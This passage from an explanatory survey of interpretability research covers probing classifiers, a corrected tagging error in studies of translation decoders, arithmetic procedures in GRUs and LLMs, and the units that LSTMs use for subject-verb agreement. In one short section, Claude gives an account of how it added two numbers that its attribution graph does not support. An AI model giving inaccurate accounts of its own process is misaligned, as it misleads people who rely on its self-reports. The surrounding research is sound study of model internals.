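They explained this by the different roles of the encoder and decoder. The encoder needs a lot of morphology to represent the source sentence in a general way, while the decoder can perhaps produce correct forms just by predicting likely words well. Attention also helps the decoder by directing it to the relevant source word at each step. If this explanation is right, a decoder without attention should have to learn more about its own language. When they trained networks without attention, the decoder's score rose to 50.38 per cent and the encoder's fell to 74.10 per cent.

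There was reason to doubt the explanation, even though it had passed a test, because the decoder had just received the word whose tag the probe was supposed to predict. In English, giving each word its most frequent tag is right about 90 per cent of the time, so a score of 54 would mean that the decoder had already lost much of the information about that word.

### Teaching the decoder morphology

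Four of the five researchers and another colleague followed up this finding in *Understanding and Improving Morphological Learning in the Neural Machine Translation Decoder* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2017). They repeated the comparison with full morphological tags. The probe's accuracy was 44.55 per cent for the German decoder and 89.5 per cent for the German encoder. For Czech, it was 36.35 per cent for the decoder and 77.0 per cent for the encoder. When they gave the probe both the decoder's state and the encoder's state at the source word with the highest attention weight, accuracy rose to 60.34 per cent for German and 48.64 per cent for Czech. They inferred that the decoder depends on the encoder and on attention to get its word forms right.

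They then tried to force the decoder to learn more morphology, in the hope of better translations. One method appended the sequence of tags to the end of each translated sentence, so that the network had to produce both. Another used every source sentence twice in training, with a marker at the start that called for either the words or the tags. The most successful method gave the decoder an additional output layer that predicted the tag of each word alongside the word itself. Training then maximised a weighted sum over the training sentences:

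(1 − λ) log P(words | source) + λ log P(tags | source)

When λ is 0, the network learns only to translate, and when λ is 1, it learns only to tag. Translations were best when λ was 0.2. The BLEU score rose by 0.6 points for English to German and by about 0.2 for English to Czech and German to English. Appending the tags to the sentence made translations worse, perhaps because each tag was then far from its word.

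In December 2017, MIT News reported that the researchers had found a "surprising omission" in the information the network used, and that correcting it had raised the accuracy of English-to-German translation by 3 per cent. That figure seems to be a misunderstanding. In the paper by Dalvi and colleagues, the 3 per cent is an improvement in tagging words from the decoder's states, while translation improved by 0.6 BLEU points.

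### The corrected figures

The researchers later revised the 2017 paper, and the decoder's scores roughly doubled. Belinkov gives the same new figures in his May 2018 thesis. The table shows the percentage of Arabic words that the probes tagged correctly.

| Network | Encoder | Decoder, conference version | Decoder, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word input, attention | 89.62 | 43.93 | 86.71 |
| Word input, no attention | 74.10 | 50.38 | 85.54 |
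| Character input, attention | 95.35 | 44.54 | 91.11 |

The new conclusion was that the encoder and decoder differ little, and the decoder is sometimes ahead. For German, the decoder's states gave 94.3 per cent accuracy on parts of speech, compared with 93.5 per cent for the encoder of the German-to-English network. For Czech, the decoder scored 71.9 per cent and the encoder 75.7 per cent.

The decoder sections of the revised paper and the thesis offer no explanation of why the old figures were wrong. But the revised paper has a new table in its appendix, which gives the accuracy of predicting the tag of the *next* word from the decoder's state. Set beside the scores that the conference version gave for the current word, it makes the cause fairly clear:

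| Translation | Current word, conference version (%) | Current word, revised (%) | Next word, revised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Arabic | 43.9 | 86.7 | 43.9 |
| English to German | 53.6 | 94.3 | 53.6 |
| English to Czech | 36.3 | 71.9 | 36.3 |
| German to English | 53.3 | 93.3 | 53.3 |
| French to English | 54.1 | 94.4 | 54.1 |

All five old scores reappear, to the decimal, as scores for predicting the next word's tag. The researchers had almost certainly paired each state with the wrong tag. The mistake is easy to make because each decoder state contains information about the word just read, but the network also uses it to choose the next word. For example, when a decoder writing "la maison blanche" has read "maison", the network uses the resulting state to choose "blanche". Pairing that state with the tag of "blanche" tests the probe on a word the decoder hasn't read yet. The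 2019 paper by Belinkov and colleagues describes the right procedure, which is to feed in the word of interest and use the resulting state.

The old figures were sound, but they measured something else, probably how much the decoder's state contains about the next word. If so, the effect of attention still makes sense. Without attention, the decoder has to carry that information itself instead of getting it from the encoder when needed, which may be why the score rose from 43.93 to 50.38. But the claim that attention keeps the decoder from learning about the words it has written no longer holds. On the corrected figures, removing attention lowers the decoder's score by 1.2 points and the encoder's by 15.5. The encoder's drop is also plausible, because with attention the decoder draws on the encoder's state at each word, so training improves all of those states, whereas without it the decoder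 receives only a summary of the sentence.

Dalvi and colleagues probably made the same mistake, since their Czech score of 36.35 matches the revision's score for the next word. The mistake would also help explain why accuracy rose so much when they added the encoder's state at the most attended source word, because the network uses that source word to choose the next word of the translation. But the thesis reports that adding this state still helped after the correction, so the misplaced tags can't be the only reason.

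The researchers nearly found the problem. They recognised that a decoder state might hold information about the next word instead of the current one, so they moved the tags forward by one word and retrained the probes. Accuracy fell by almost 15 per cent, which they took as support for the original pairing. But if the tags were already one word ahead, this change put them two words ahead, so a fall would be expected. Moving the tags back one word would have revealed the error.

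A similar error affected a later study of how translation networks distinguish the senses of ambiguous nouns. Tang, Sennrich and Nivre, in *Erratum to Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation*, report that a bug had corrupted the decoder states in their 2019 paper. After they fixed it, the decoder's score for a German-to-English transformer rose from 91.2 to 98.3 per cent, above the encoder's 97.2. The original paper had suggested that the decoder scored lower because its states must also help to choose a word from the whole vocabulary, and this additional information might interfere with the probe. In both cases the researchers had a plausible explanation for a result that was due to their own code. A low probe score is especially risky to interpret because either misaligned labels or missing information can produce it.

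### What is left of the follow-up

The correction doesn't affect the gains of 0.2 to 0.6 BLEU points, because Dalvi and colleagues measured them without a probe, by comparing translations from networks trained with and without tags. But it does remove their reason for expecting a gain, which was that the decoder learned much less morphology than the encoder.

Belinkov keeps the experiments in his thesis but changes the rationale. He starts from the open question of whether translation could benefit if the decoder learned more morphology than it already does. He calls the work a good example of how analysis can improve a system, and writes that the discovery of "quite informative representations" in both encoder and decoder motivated it. In 2017 the motive had been nearly the opposite. This is therefore weak evidence that looking inside a network helps to improve it, since the experiment worked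 even though the analysis that prompted it was wrong.

Why it worked is uncertain. The tags came from an automatic tagger, so they gave the network information that was not in the translations. This could help a network trained on only 210,000 sentence pairs even if its decoder had no particular weakness. Czech fits this explanation less well, because its gain was smaller than German's even though it has more word forms and had a smaller training set. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that there were too few examples of each Czech form to learn from.

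The 3 per cent improvement in tagging may also need reinterpreting. The additional output layer trained the decoder to predict the tag of the word it was about to write, and if the probes used the misplaced tags, they measured that same ability.

### Testing whether the network uses what it encodes

The corrected scores show that the decoder's states encode a good deal of morphology, but not that the decoder uses it to choose words. In the English-to-Arabic network, removing attention made the translations far worse, lowering the BLEU score from 13.37 to 5.04, but the probe's accuracy at identifying parts of speech from the decoder's states fell only from 86.71 to 85.54 per cent. Vanmassenhove and colleagues found a similar gap between the tense their classifier recovered and the tense of the translations.

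*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2021) tested this more directly, using training sets in which a property such as tense could not help with the task. Networks trained on them could still encode the property.

To find out whether a network depends on a property, a researcher can erase it and see what breaks. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) called this *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe to predict the property, which gives a direction w in the space of hidden states, scaled to length 1. They then removed each state's component along that direction:

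x′ = x − (w · x)w

For example, let w be (0.6, 0.8) and let the state x be (2, 1). Then w · x is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and x′ is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). Now w · x′ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The same step gives 0 for every word, so a probe that relies on w can no longer tell words apart. Other directions may still carry the property, so the researchers trained a new probe on the altered states, removed its direction, and repeated this until a linear probe did no better than guessing. They then let the network continue from the altered states and measured how much worse its predictions became. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

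They applied this method to BERT's predictions of missing words. A probe's accuracy in predicting a property was a poor guide to how much those predictions worsened when the property was removed. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, so a network may still have access to the property in a more complicated form. It can also remove other information that lies along the same directions, in which case the damage overstates the property's importance. A similar test on the English-to-Arabic decoder could erase grammatical number and count how many more nouns come out with the wrong ending.

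## Which procedure a network follows in arithmetic

The probes described so far test what a network's vectors contain. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) used probes on the harder question of which steps a network takes to reach its answer. They chose sums with nested brackets, a task for which they could write down the possible procedures in full. They had first tried the idea in a workshop paper, *Diagnostic classifiers* (Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema, 2016).

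### Networks that do sums

The vocabulary consists of the whole numbers from −10 to 10, "plus", "minus" and the two brackets. Every operation has its own pair of brackets, so "( ten minus ( five plus three ) )" can only mean 2. Each bracket counts as a word, so an expression with nine numbers is 33 words long.

The researchers trained 20 simple recurrent networks (Elman networks) and 20 gated recurrent units (GRUs). All were tiny, with 15 hidden units and word vectors of two numbers. The training set had expressions containing one, two, four, five and seven numbers, with 3,000 of each length. A linear output layer turned the last hidden state into the predicted value.

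The test used expressions with up to nine numbers, including lengths missing from the training set. Most of the GRUs did well, and their average squared error rose only slowly as expressions got longer. Three of the plain networks failed even on expressions with three numbers, and the researchers could not tell how much the other 17 had learnt about brackets. In an extended abstract with the same title, Hupkes and Zuidema (2018) made the stronger claim that plain networks cannot find a solution that generalises. The rest of the analysis concerns the best GRU.

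### Two ways to work out the same sum

The recursive procedure works out the value of each bracket before combining it with what came before. At an opening bracket, it stores the current value and the pending operator and starts again from zero. At the closing bracket, it retrieves both and uses the operator to combine the stored value with the bracket's value.

The cumulative procedure keeps one running total and adds or subtracts each number as soon as it arrives. To do so, it must track a "mode", meaning whether to add or subtract the next number. A "minus" flips the mode, and a "plus" leaves it unchanged. The procedure stores the mode at every opening bracket and restores it at the matching closing bracket.

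| Word | Recursive value | Put aside | Cumulative total | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | 0 + | 0 | add |
| five | 5 | 0 + | 5 | add |
| minus | 5 | 0 + | 5 | subtract |
| ( | 0 | 0 +, 5 − | 5 | subtract |
| two | 2 | 0 +, 5 − | 3 | subtract |
| plus | 2 | 0 +, 5 − | 3 | subtract |
| three | 5 | 0 +, 5 − | 0 | subtract |
| ) | 0 | 0 + | 0 | subtract |
| ) | 0 | nothing | 0 | add |

Both procedures end at 0, so the network's answers can't show which one it follows. But their intermediate values differ. After "two", the recursive value is 2 and the cumulative total is 3. After "three", they are 5 and 0.

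The two procedures also differ in what the network has to store. The cumulative procedure requires it to store signs. For example, the final 2 raises the total in 8 − ((5 − 7) − 2) but lowers it in 8 + ((5 − 7) − 2), because the operator after the 8 is different. The recursive procedure requires it to store both the signs and the unfinished values, which is difficult with 15 units when brackets are deeply nested.

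### What the probes found

Hupkes and colleagues trained three probes on the GRU's hidden states to predict, after every word, the recursive value, the cumulative total and the mode. They used linear probes so that the probes would only extract values already in the state and not do the arithmetic themselves.

On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the cumulative probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the true totals, compared with 0.52 for the recursive probe. Squaring these correlations shows that the cumulative probe accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation and the recursive probe for 27 per cent. The mode probe was right 98 to 100 per cent of the time on expressions with up to five numbers, and 93 per cent of the time on those with nine. The researchers concluded that the GRU roughly follows the cumulative procedure. That would also explain why its answers got slightly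 worse as expressions got longer, since small errors in a running total add up.

The researchers had first tried colouring single units, as Karpathy and colleagues did. Two of the 15 units changed sharply whenever the mode flipped, but the output layer gave one of them almost no weight, and the researchers found it hard to draw definite conclusions from the pictures. With the probes, they could test a hypothesis on thousands of expressions at once.

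### A third procedure that would fit

The probes for the cumulative procedure did very well on "left-branching" expressions, such as ((5 − 2) + 3), where all the opening brackets come at the start, but badly on "right-branching" ones, such as (5 − (2 + 3)), where all the closing brackets come at the end. Hupkes and colleagues noticed that right-branching expressions should be easier for this procedure, because no number follows a closing bracket and so it never has to restore a stored mode.

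The pattern weakens their conclusion more than they acknowledged. On a left-branching expression, the recursive value and the cumulative total are the same at every word, because the recursive procedure sets aside only zeros. A good fit there can't favour either candidate. The two differ most clearly on right-branching expressions, where the favoured candidate fitted poorly. This failure barely affects the correlation of 0.95, because only one of the 1,430 ways to bracket nine numbers is fully right-branching.

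A cruder procedure, which ignores the brackets and gives each number the sign of the operator just before it, would produce the same pattern. It would get ((5 − 2) + 3) right but evaluate (5 − (2 + 3)) as 6 instead of 0. The GRU's answers were in fact much worse on right-branching expressions, such as the second. The GRU can't be following this shortcut alone, because the mode probe was almost perfect on expressions with five numbers. But it might track the brackets when there are few and rely more on the shortcut as the number of brackets grows. Hupkes and colleagues did not test a procedure of this kind.

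The researchers found another departure from the cumulative procedure. The true total stays constant at brackets and operators and jumps at numbers, but the probe's predictions changed a little at every word. They suggested that the network integrates each number gradually. This gradual change also makes the comparison between the candidate procedures slightly unfair, because the recursive value drops to zero at every opening bracket, and a network whose state changes smoothly will fit that target badly whichever procedure it follows.

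Comparing two candidates has one advantage over using an ordinary probe. Both probes were linear and used the same hidden states, so the gap between them can't come from an overly powerful probe. But the comparison shows only that the network encodes the running total. An intervention could show whether the network uses it, and would give opposite results for the two procedures. Suppose researchers raised the value stored in the state after "two" in the worked example by 3. If that value is a running total, it goes from 3 to 6 and the answer rises from 0 to 3. If it is the value of the inner bracket, it goes from 2 to 5, the bracket comes to 8, and the answer falls to −3. Hupkes and colleagues did not intervene on this network, but researchers soon used probes to guide interventions on subject-verb agreement.

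The method also needs procedures that can be written as a list of values, one for each word, as they can in arithmetic. For most language tasks, such as translation, nobody can specify what the intermediate value should be after each word, so there is nothing to train the probes on.

### A network whose procedure is known

Even a correct choice between the two procedures would leave open how 15 units add two numbers. Hupkes and colleagues could answer that only for a simpler design, a tree network. It receives the bracket structure from outside and applies one formula to each bracket, starting with the innermost:

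p = tanh(W[x₁, x₂, x₃] + b)

Here x₁ and x₃ are the vectors of the left and right numbers, x₂ is the vector of the operator, and p is the vector for the whole bracket. The tree network is therefore recursive by construction. Eight such networks were trained to decide which of two expressions is larger, or whether they are equal. Six were right 98 to 99 per cent of the time, and the other two did no better than guessing.

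Every vector had two components, so the researchers could plot each stage. The matrix W sends left numbers and right numbers in almost perpendicular directions. The operator then pushes the sum of the three vectors (left number, operator and right number) far out along one axis if it is "plus" and along the other if it is "minus". Finally, tanh squashes that large coordinate to about 1, while the other still varies with the numbers. When the result becomes part of a larger bracket, W sends it in the same directions as a single number, so the network can repeat the step. This full account of the computation depended on having two dimensions and a procedure fixed in advance.

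### Numbers on a helix

Large language models learn to add without anyone deliberately teaching them. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three transformers with 6 to 8 billion weights: GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1. They tested each model on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia 77.2 per cent and Llama 98.0 per cent.

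They began with the vector for each number after GPT-J's first layer. One direction in these vectors grew steadily with the number, while others went up and down in cycles of 2, 5 and 10. A cycle of 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and a cycle of 10 follows the last digit. They added a cycle of 100 and described the vector for a number *a* as a weighted mixture of nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

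With a single cycle, this describes a helix, a curve that circles while moving steadily forward. Each cycle works like a clock face. On a dial with ten hours, 36 is at 6 and 59 is at 9. Adding them moves the hand nine hours on from 6, past the top, to 5. On a dial with a hundred hours, the same sum ends at 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the models add this way, using a procedure that earlier researchers had found in very small transformers and named the Clock.

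Unlike Hupkes and colleagues, they tested their description by intervention, using a method called activation patching. They ran a model on a sum such as 36 + 59 and saved its state at the first number. They then ran it on a sum with a different first number, replaced the state there, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. They replaced it with either the saved state or an approximation of that state built from the nine helix quantities. For comparison, they also tried an approximation built from the saved state's first nine principal components, the directions along which the states vary most. The table gives the rise in GPT-J's score for the original answer at the best layer.

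| Task | Saved state | Helix | Nine principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| Remainder when a is divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

The helix preserved most of the information needed for addition. Erasing the helix directions hurt addition about as much as erasing the whole state, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. These results are much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy that the model uses the representation. But the helix did worse than the principal components on three of the six tasks. One of the three was solving x − a = 0, where the answer is simply the number *a*, so the vectors must hold something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

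To trace how GPT-J adds two numbers, the researchers patched its parts one by one. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions, and feed-forward units, which process one position at a time. Some attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two numbers to the last position. The feed-forward units of layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those of layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Patching in 20 of the 448 attention heads had 84 per cent of the effect of patching in all of them. When the researchers kept only 1 per cent of the feed-forward units and held the rest at their average values, the model still completed 80 per cent of the sums.

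Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J relies on identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not find this calculation in the model. Their claim about the other two models rests mainly on finding a helix for the sum at the last position. A model that represents numbers as helices would probably have one there however it added, even if it used a memorised table of sums. As with the GRU, finding a value that the procedure should produce is weaker evidence than finding the step that produces it. They also allow that the Clock may be one method among several. The helix for the sum had less effect in Llama than in the other models, and a model that splits numbers into single digits would need further steps to put them together.

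### Tracing a sum through Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied its small commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, without starting from a list of candidate procedures. They first trained a replacement for the model's feed-forward units, made of 30 million features. Like those of a sparse autoencoder, these features are mostly off and often have a recognisable meaning. For a given prompt, they then drew an attribution graph. Its nodes are the features that are on, and its links show how strongly each feature raises or lowers other features or the output. They removed the weak links and grouped similar features by hand.

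The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths. One estimates the sum, with features for "near 36" and "near 60" leading to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other finds the last digit, with features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" leading to a feature for "the sum ends in 5". The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, so the two paths together give the correct answer even though the estimate is off by 3.

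Lindsey and colleagues describe "lookup-table features" between the input digits and the sum's last digit, each of which responds to one pair of digits, such as 6 and 9. Such a step helps because a unit that adds up a contribution from each number and turns on above a threshold can't turn on for all the sums that end in 5 and no others. If it turns on for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8, it must also turn on for 6 + 8 or 7 + 9, because the same four contributions make up both pairs of sums.

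The feature for 6 and 9 also turned on where no sum was written. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995, apparently by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9 in Claude itself, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. A sum of 9 and 9 ends in 8, so the prediction changed as the graph implies. This change is hard to explain if the feature only accompanies the calculation.

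When asked how it had got 95, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. The graph showed no such steps. Lindsey and colleagues think the model can do sums without being able to report how, because it learnt to explain them from explanations in its training text and learnt to do them separately. The graph is incomplete, so it doesn't quite rule out some carrying elsewhere, but the model's account is clearly poor evidence about its procedure.

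Researchers can build graphs of this kind without writing procedures down beforehand, but the graphs describe the replacement model, which only approximates the original, and they take the attention patterns as given. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. For addition, the graphs don't explain how the model recognises that a citation or a table of measurements calls for a sum.

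A table of digit pairs and a turning dial may be partly the same procedure. Suppose a unit receives cos(2π(a − 6)/10) + cos(2π(b − 9)/10), which it can get from the ten-hour dials of two helices. This input reaches its maximum of 2 only when *a* ends in 6 and *b* ends in 9, and the next highest value is 1.81, so a unit with a threshold of 1.9 is a lookup-table feature. A full set of such units could build the helix for the sum without multiplying any cosines, which might be why Kantamneni and Tegmark didn't find the multiplication. The two teams studied different models, so this is a guess, but it could be tested in GPT-J. If the model uses a table, disabling the units for one pair of digits should spoil only sums with that pair, whereas damage to a general rule for turning the dial should affect all digits alike.

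## Subject and verb agreement: from error counts to the units responsible

Hupkes and colleagues could list the value a network should hold after every word of a sum. This is rarely possible with ordinary language, but agreement between subject and verb comes close. "Key" takes "is" and "keys" takes "are", so a network has to store whether the subject is singular or plural until it reaches the verb. Researchers studying how LSTMs do this began by counting errors in 2016, and by 2019 they were examining the connections between single units.

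### Errors by number of attractors

In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with the plural "keys", although the nearer noun, "cabinet", is singular. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor: a noun that stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number. People sometimes make the verb agree with an attractor by mistake. To avoid this, a network must identify the subject, and that depends on the structure of the sentence as well as the order of its nouns.

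The researchers collected about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences with a present-tense verb. They trained on 121,500 of them and kept 1.21 million for testing, so that the test set would include enough sentences with several attractors, which are rare. An LSTM with 50 units received the words before the verb and predicted whether the verb was singular or plural. Each word was a one-hot vector, so the network could not use the "s" at the end of a plural noun.

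The network was wrong in only 0.83 per cent of the test sentences. This is weak evidence that it had learned grammar, because another LSTM that received only the common nouns was wrong in just 4.2 per cent. In most sentences the nouns alone are enough to predict the verb's number. The gap was wider when the last noun before the verb was an attractor. In those sentences the full network's error rate was 6.5 per cent for singular subjects and 5.4 per cent for plural ones, while the noun-only network's was 46.4 per cent. With four attractors, the full network was wrong 17.6 per cent of the time, and the noun-only networks up to 84 per cent.

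The full network seems to have relied heavily on small grammatical words. When a relative clause contained a single attractor, the network's error rate was 9.9 per cent if a word such as "that" introduced the clause and 25 per cent if there was no such word, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are".

All these networks had learnt from sentences labelled with whether the verb was singular or plural. Linzen and colleagues also trained an LSTM only to predict the next word, and counted it as correct if it gave the right form of the verb a higher probability than the wrong one. They then ran the same test on a much larger language model from Google, with two layers of 8,192 units.

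| Training | All sentences (% wrong) | One attractor (% wrong) | Four attractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of the verb, 50 units | 0.83 | 4.1 | 17.6% wrong |
| Next word, 50 units | 6.78 | 32.6 | worse than guessing |
| Next word, Google's model | not tested | 28.5 | worse than always choosing the singular |

Google's model had almost 2,000 times as many weights as the small one, but its error rate was nearly as high on sentences with a single attractor. "Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies" concluded that an LSTM can't learn agreement well enough from predicting words alone and needs direct training on the task.

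They also plotted the 50 units of the network trained on verb number. One unit tracked the grammatical number of "toys" through "The toys of the boy", but in "The toys that the boy" it reset at "that" and switched to the number of "boy", the subject of the next verb. In a longer relative clause, the same unit gradually stopped tracking number, and the network made a wrong prediction. The plots suggest a cause for the error, but the researchers did not change any units to test it.

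### Sentences without meaning

A network could also choose the right verb by association. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", it might choose "bark" over "barks" because barking is associated with dogs rather than neighbourhoods. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, removed this kind of clue. In four languages, they took sentences with at least three words between the two that must agree, and replaced every noun, verb, adjective and adverb with a random word of the same grammatical form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The new sentence is nonsense, but "finds" must still be singular to agree with "It".

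They trained LSTMs with two layers of 650 units on Wikipedia text, purely to predict the next word. For comparison, they trained LSTMs that could use only five words at a time, and a model that counts five-word sequences. The table gives each model's percentage of correct choices.

| Language | Real sentences in the test | LSTM, real | LSTM, meaningless | Five-word LSTM, meaningless | Five-word counts, meaningless |
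|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 119 | 92.1 | 85.5 | 78.0 | 52.8 |
| English | 41 | 81.0 | 74.1 | 58.2 | 43.4 |
| Hebrew | 373 | 94.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 61.7 |
| Russian | 442 | 96.1 | 88.8 | 85.7 | 56.8 |

The LSTM lost between 7 and 14 points on meaningless sentences but stayed well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so associations between words can't explain most of its success. However, the five-word LSTM did nearly as well in Russian and Hebrew. Many of these sentences must therefore contain a nearby clue. In one Italian example, an adjective between the two agreeing words shares their number.

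The English average combines two opposite changes. When a clause separated subject and verb, accuracy fell from 89.6 per cent on real sentences to 68.7 per cent on nonsense ones. When the sentence joined two verbs, as in the example above, accuracy rose from 67.5 to 82.5 per cent, apparently because several of the real sentences were ambiguous. In "if you have any questions or need", for instance, "need" could also be a noun. Judging from the averages, only about 25 of the 41 real sentences had a clause between subject and verb, so the fall of 21 points is uncertain. But it suggests that meaning helped considerably with agreement between English subjects and verbs, which later researchers studied most.

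Italian speakers took the same test, choosing between the two forms. They were right 94.5 per cent of the time on real sentences and 88.4 per cent on meaningless ones, only 2 to 3 points better than the LSTM. These speakers know Italian grammar, yet they lost about as much accuracy as the network on the meaningless sentences, so such a drop does not prove that a network lacks grammar.

Gulordava and colleagues also tested their English network on the Wikipedia sentences with attractors. It made far fewer errors than Google's model and did almost as well as the network that Linzen and colleagues had trained to predict verb number. A network can therefore learn agreement just by predicting words, contrary to what Linzen's group concluded in 2016. Gulordava's group credited careful tuning but did not establish which differences mattered. Training on Wikipedia, the source of the test sentences,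 may also have helped their network.

### Correcting the hidden state during reading

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) used probes to find where Gulordava's English network stores the subject's number and when it loses that information, which counts of right and wrong verbs do not show. They recorded the hidden state, the memory cells and the three gates in each of the two layers, and trained a separate probe on each of these ten vectors to predict whether the main verb would be singular or plural.

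The probes did best on the second layer's memory cells. Averaged over all the words, they were right 91 per cent of the time in sentences where the network went on to choose the right verb form, and 65 per cent of the time where it chose the wrong one.

The researchers then trained a separate probe for each position in the sentence and tested it at all the others. They used sentences with five words between subject and verb and an attractor in the middle. In sentences that the network got right, probes trained on the words between subject and verb worked well at one another's positions, but probes trained at the subject or the verb transferred poorly. The network therefore seems to encode number in one way at the subject and in another, more stable way between the subject and the verb.

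In sentences that the network got wrong, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any attractor had appeared. After the attractor, they did worse than chance. Giulianelli and colleagues took this to mean that the network had lost the subject's number. The network more likely replaced it with the attractor's number, because a probe that does worse than chance is picking up the opposite number.

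The subject was thus a promising place to intervene. The researchers stopped the network just after the subject, used their probes to predict the verb's number, and moved the hidden states and memory cells slightly so that the predictions came closer to the correct answer. If a probe computes the probability of a plural verb from a state h as a logistic regression does, the update is:

p = σ(w · h + b)

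h′ = h + η(y − p)w

Here y is 1 if the correct verb is plural and 0 if it is singular, and the step size η was 0.5. Suppose w is (2, −1), b is 0 and the state after a plural subject is (0, 1). Then w · h is −1 and p is 0.27, so the probe wrongly predicts a singular verb. The update adds 0.5 × 0.73 × (2, −1) to the state, which becomes (0.73, 0.63) and raises p to 0.70. If p had started at 0.99, the state would hardly have changed. After this single correction, the network processed the rest of the sentence as usual.

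On Gulordava's English sentences, accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent for the real ones and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent for the meaningless ones. There were only 41 real sentences, so the larger gain is only three more correct answers. The gain on meaningless sentences is better evidence, because it is about 18 more correct answers out of 369. The correction also lasted, since probes at later words became more accurate too, even those trained on the gates, which the researchers had not changed.

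This experiment provides evidence that the information the probe located affects the network's choice of verb, since a small change along the probe's direction altered which verb the network rated more likely several words later. The method can't be used to improve a language model in practice, because the correction requires someone to supply the right answer. The researchers did not test steps of the same size in random directions, although such steps would be unlikely to shift the network towards the correct grammatical number in particular.

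### Removing units one at a time

The correction changed many units at once. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, looked for the individual units responsible for agreement in the same English network. They generated sentences from simple templates, 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns. They then held each of the network's 1,300 units at zero, one at a time, and repeated the test.

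Two units in the second layer stood out. The network failed on plural subjects without unit 776 and on singular subjects without unit 988. The table gives the percentage of correct verbs, and a dash means a drop of less than 10 points.

| Example | Intact | Without 988 | Without 776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | 54.2 | – |
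| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | – | 48.0 |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | – | 78.3 |
| the boys near Pat greet | 68.9 | – | 39.9 |
| the boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | 54.0 | – |
| the boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | – | 63.7 |
| Wikipedia sentences from the 2016 study | 93.9 | – | 75.3 |

Removing one of the network's 1,300 units reduced its accuracy to chance on sentences with an attractor. Donnelly and Roegiest found a much smaller effect for OpenAI's sentiment unit, but they removed that unit only from a classifier's input, not from the running network.

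The gates of the two units keep the subject's number in memory until the verb is due. When the network reads a singular subject, the input gate of unit 988 opens and a strongly negative value enters the cell. The input gate then mostly closes and the forget gate stays near 1, so a later noun can't overwrite the value. When the verb is due, the output gate opens. The weights from the unit to singular verbs are also negative, so the product is positive and raises the probability of those verbs. Unit 776 does the same for plurals.

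The network can still handle "the boy near the car greets" without unit 988 because other units also track number. Lakretz and colleagues found ten that store the number of the latest noun, whatever its role in the sentence. These units favor the correct verb form when that noun matches the subject in number, and the wrong form when it is an attractor. Removing all ten hurt performance on easy sentences more than removing random sets of ten.

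The researchers also found that the two long-range units nearly always held the correct number, even when the network chose the wrong verb. They suspected that the short-range units had outweighed them. The accuracy of the long-range units is hard to reconcile with the finding by Giulianelli and colleagues that errors begin at the subject. The results may differ partly because the template sentences use a few simple nouns, while Wikipedia has subjects whose number is unclear. A probe of the whole state also combines both kinds of unit, so it could give the wrong number at an attractor while unit 776 or 988 still holds the correct one.

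Something must also control when the gates open and close. The researchers trained a regression on all the units to predict how deeply each word sits in the grammatical structure of its sentence, and then examined the units with the largest weights. The value of unit 1150 rose at the subject, stayed high until the main verb, and dropped just after it. This unit had unusually strong connections to the two number units, positive to their forget gates and negative to their input gates. While its value is high, it therefore pushes the number units to keep their values and block new ones.

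This is a partial mechanism, with a store, a signal that protects it, and a connection to the output. The evidence is weaker for the protecting signal than for the store. Removing all the "syntax units" together made the network worse at most of the sentences with an attractor, but unit 1150 did not stand out when the researchers removed units one at a time. They inferred its role from its values and weights, and did not hold its value low mid-sentence to check whether the number units lost the number they stored.

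### Grammar or shallow cues

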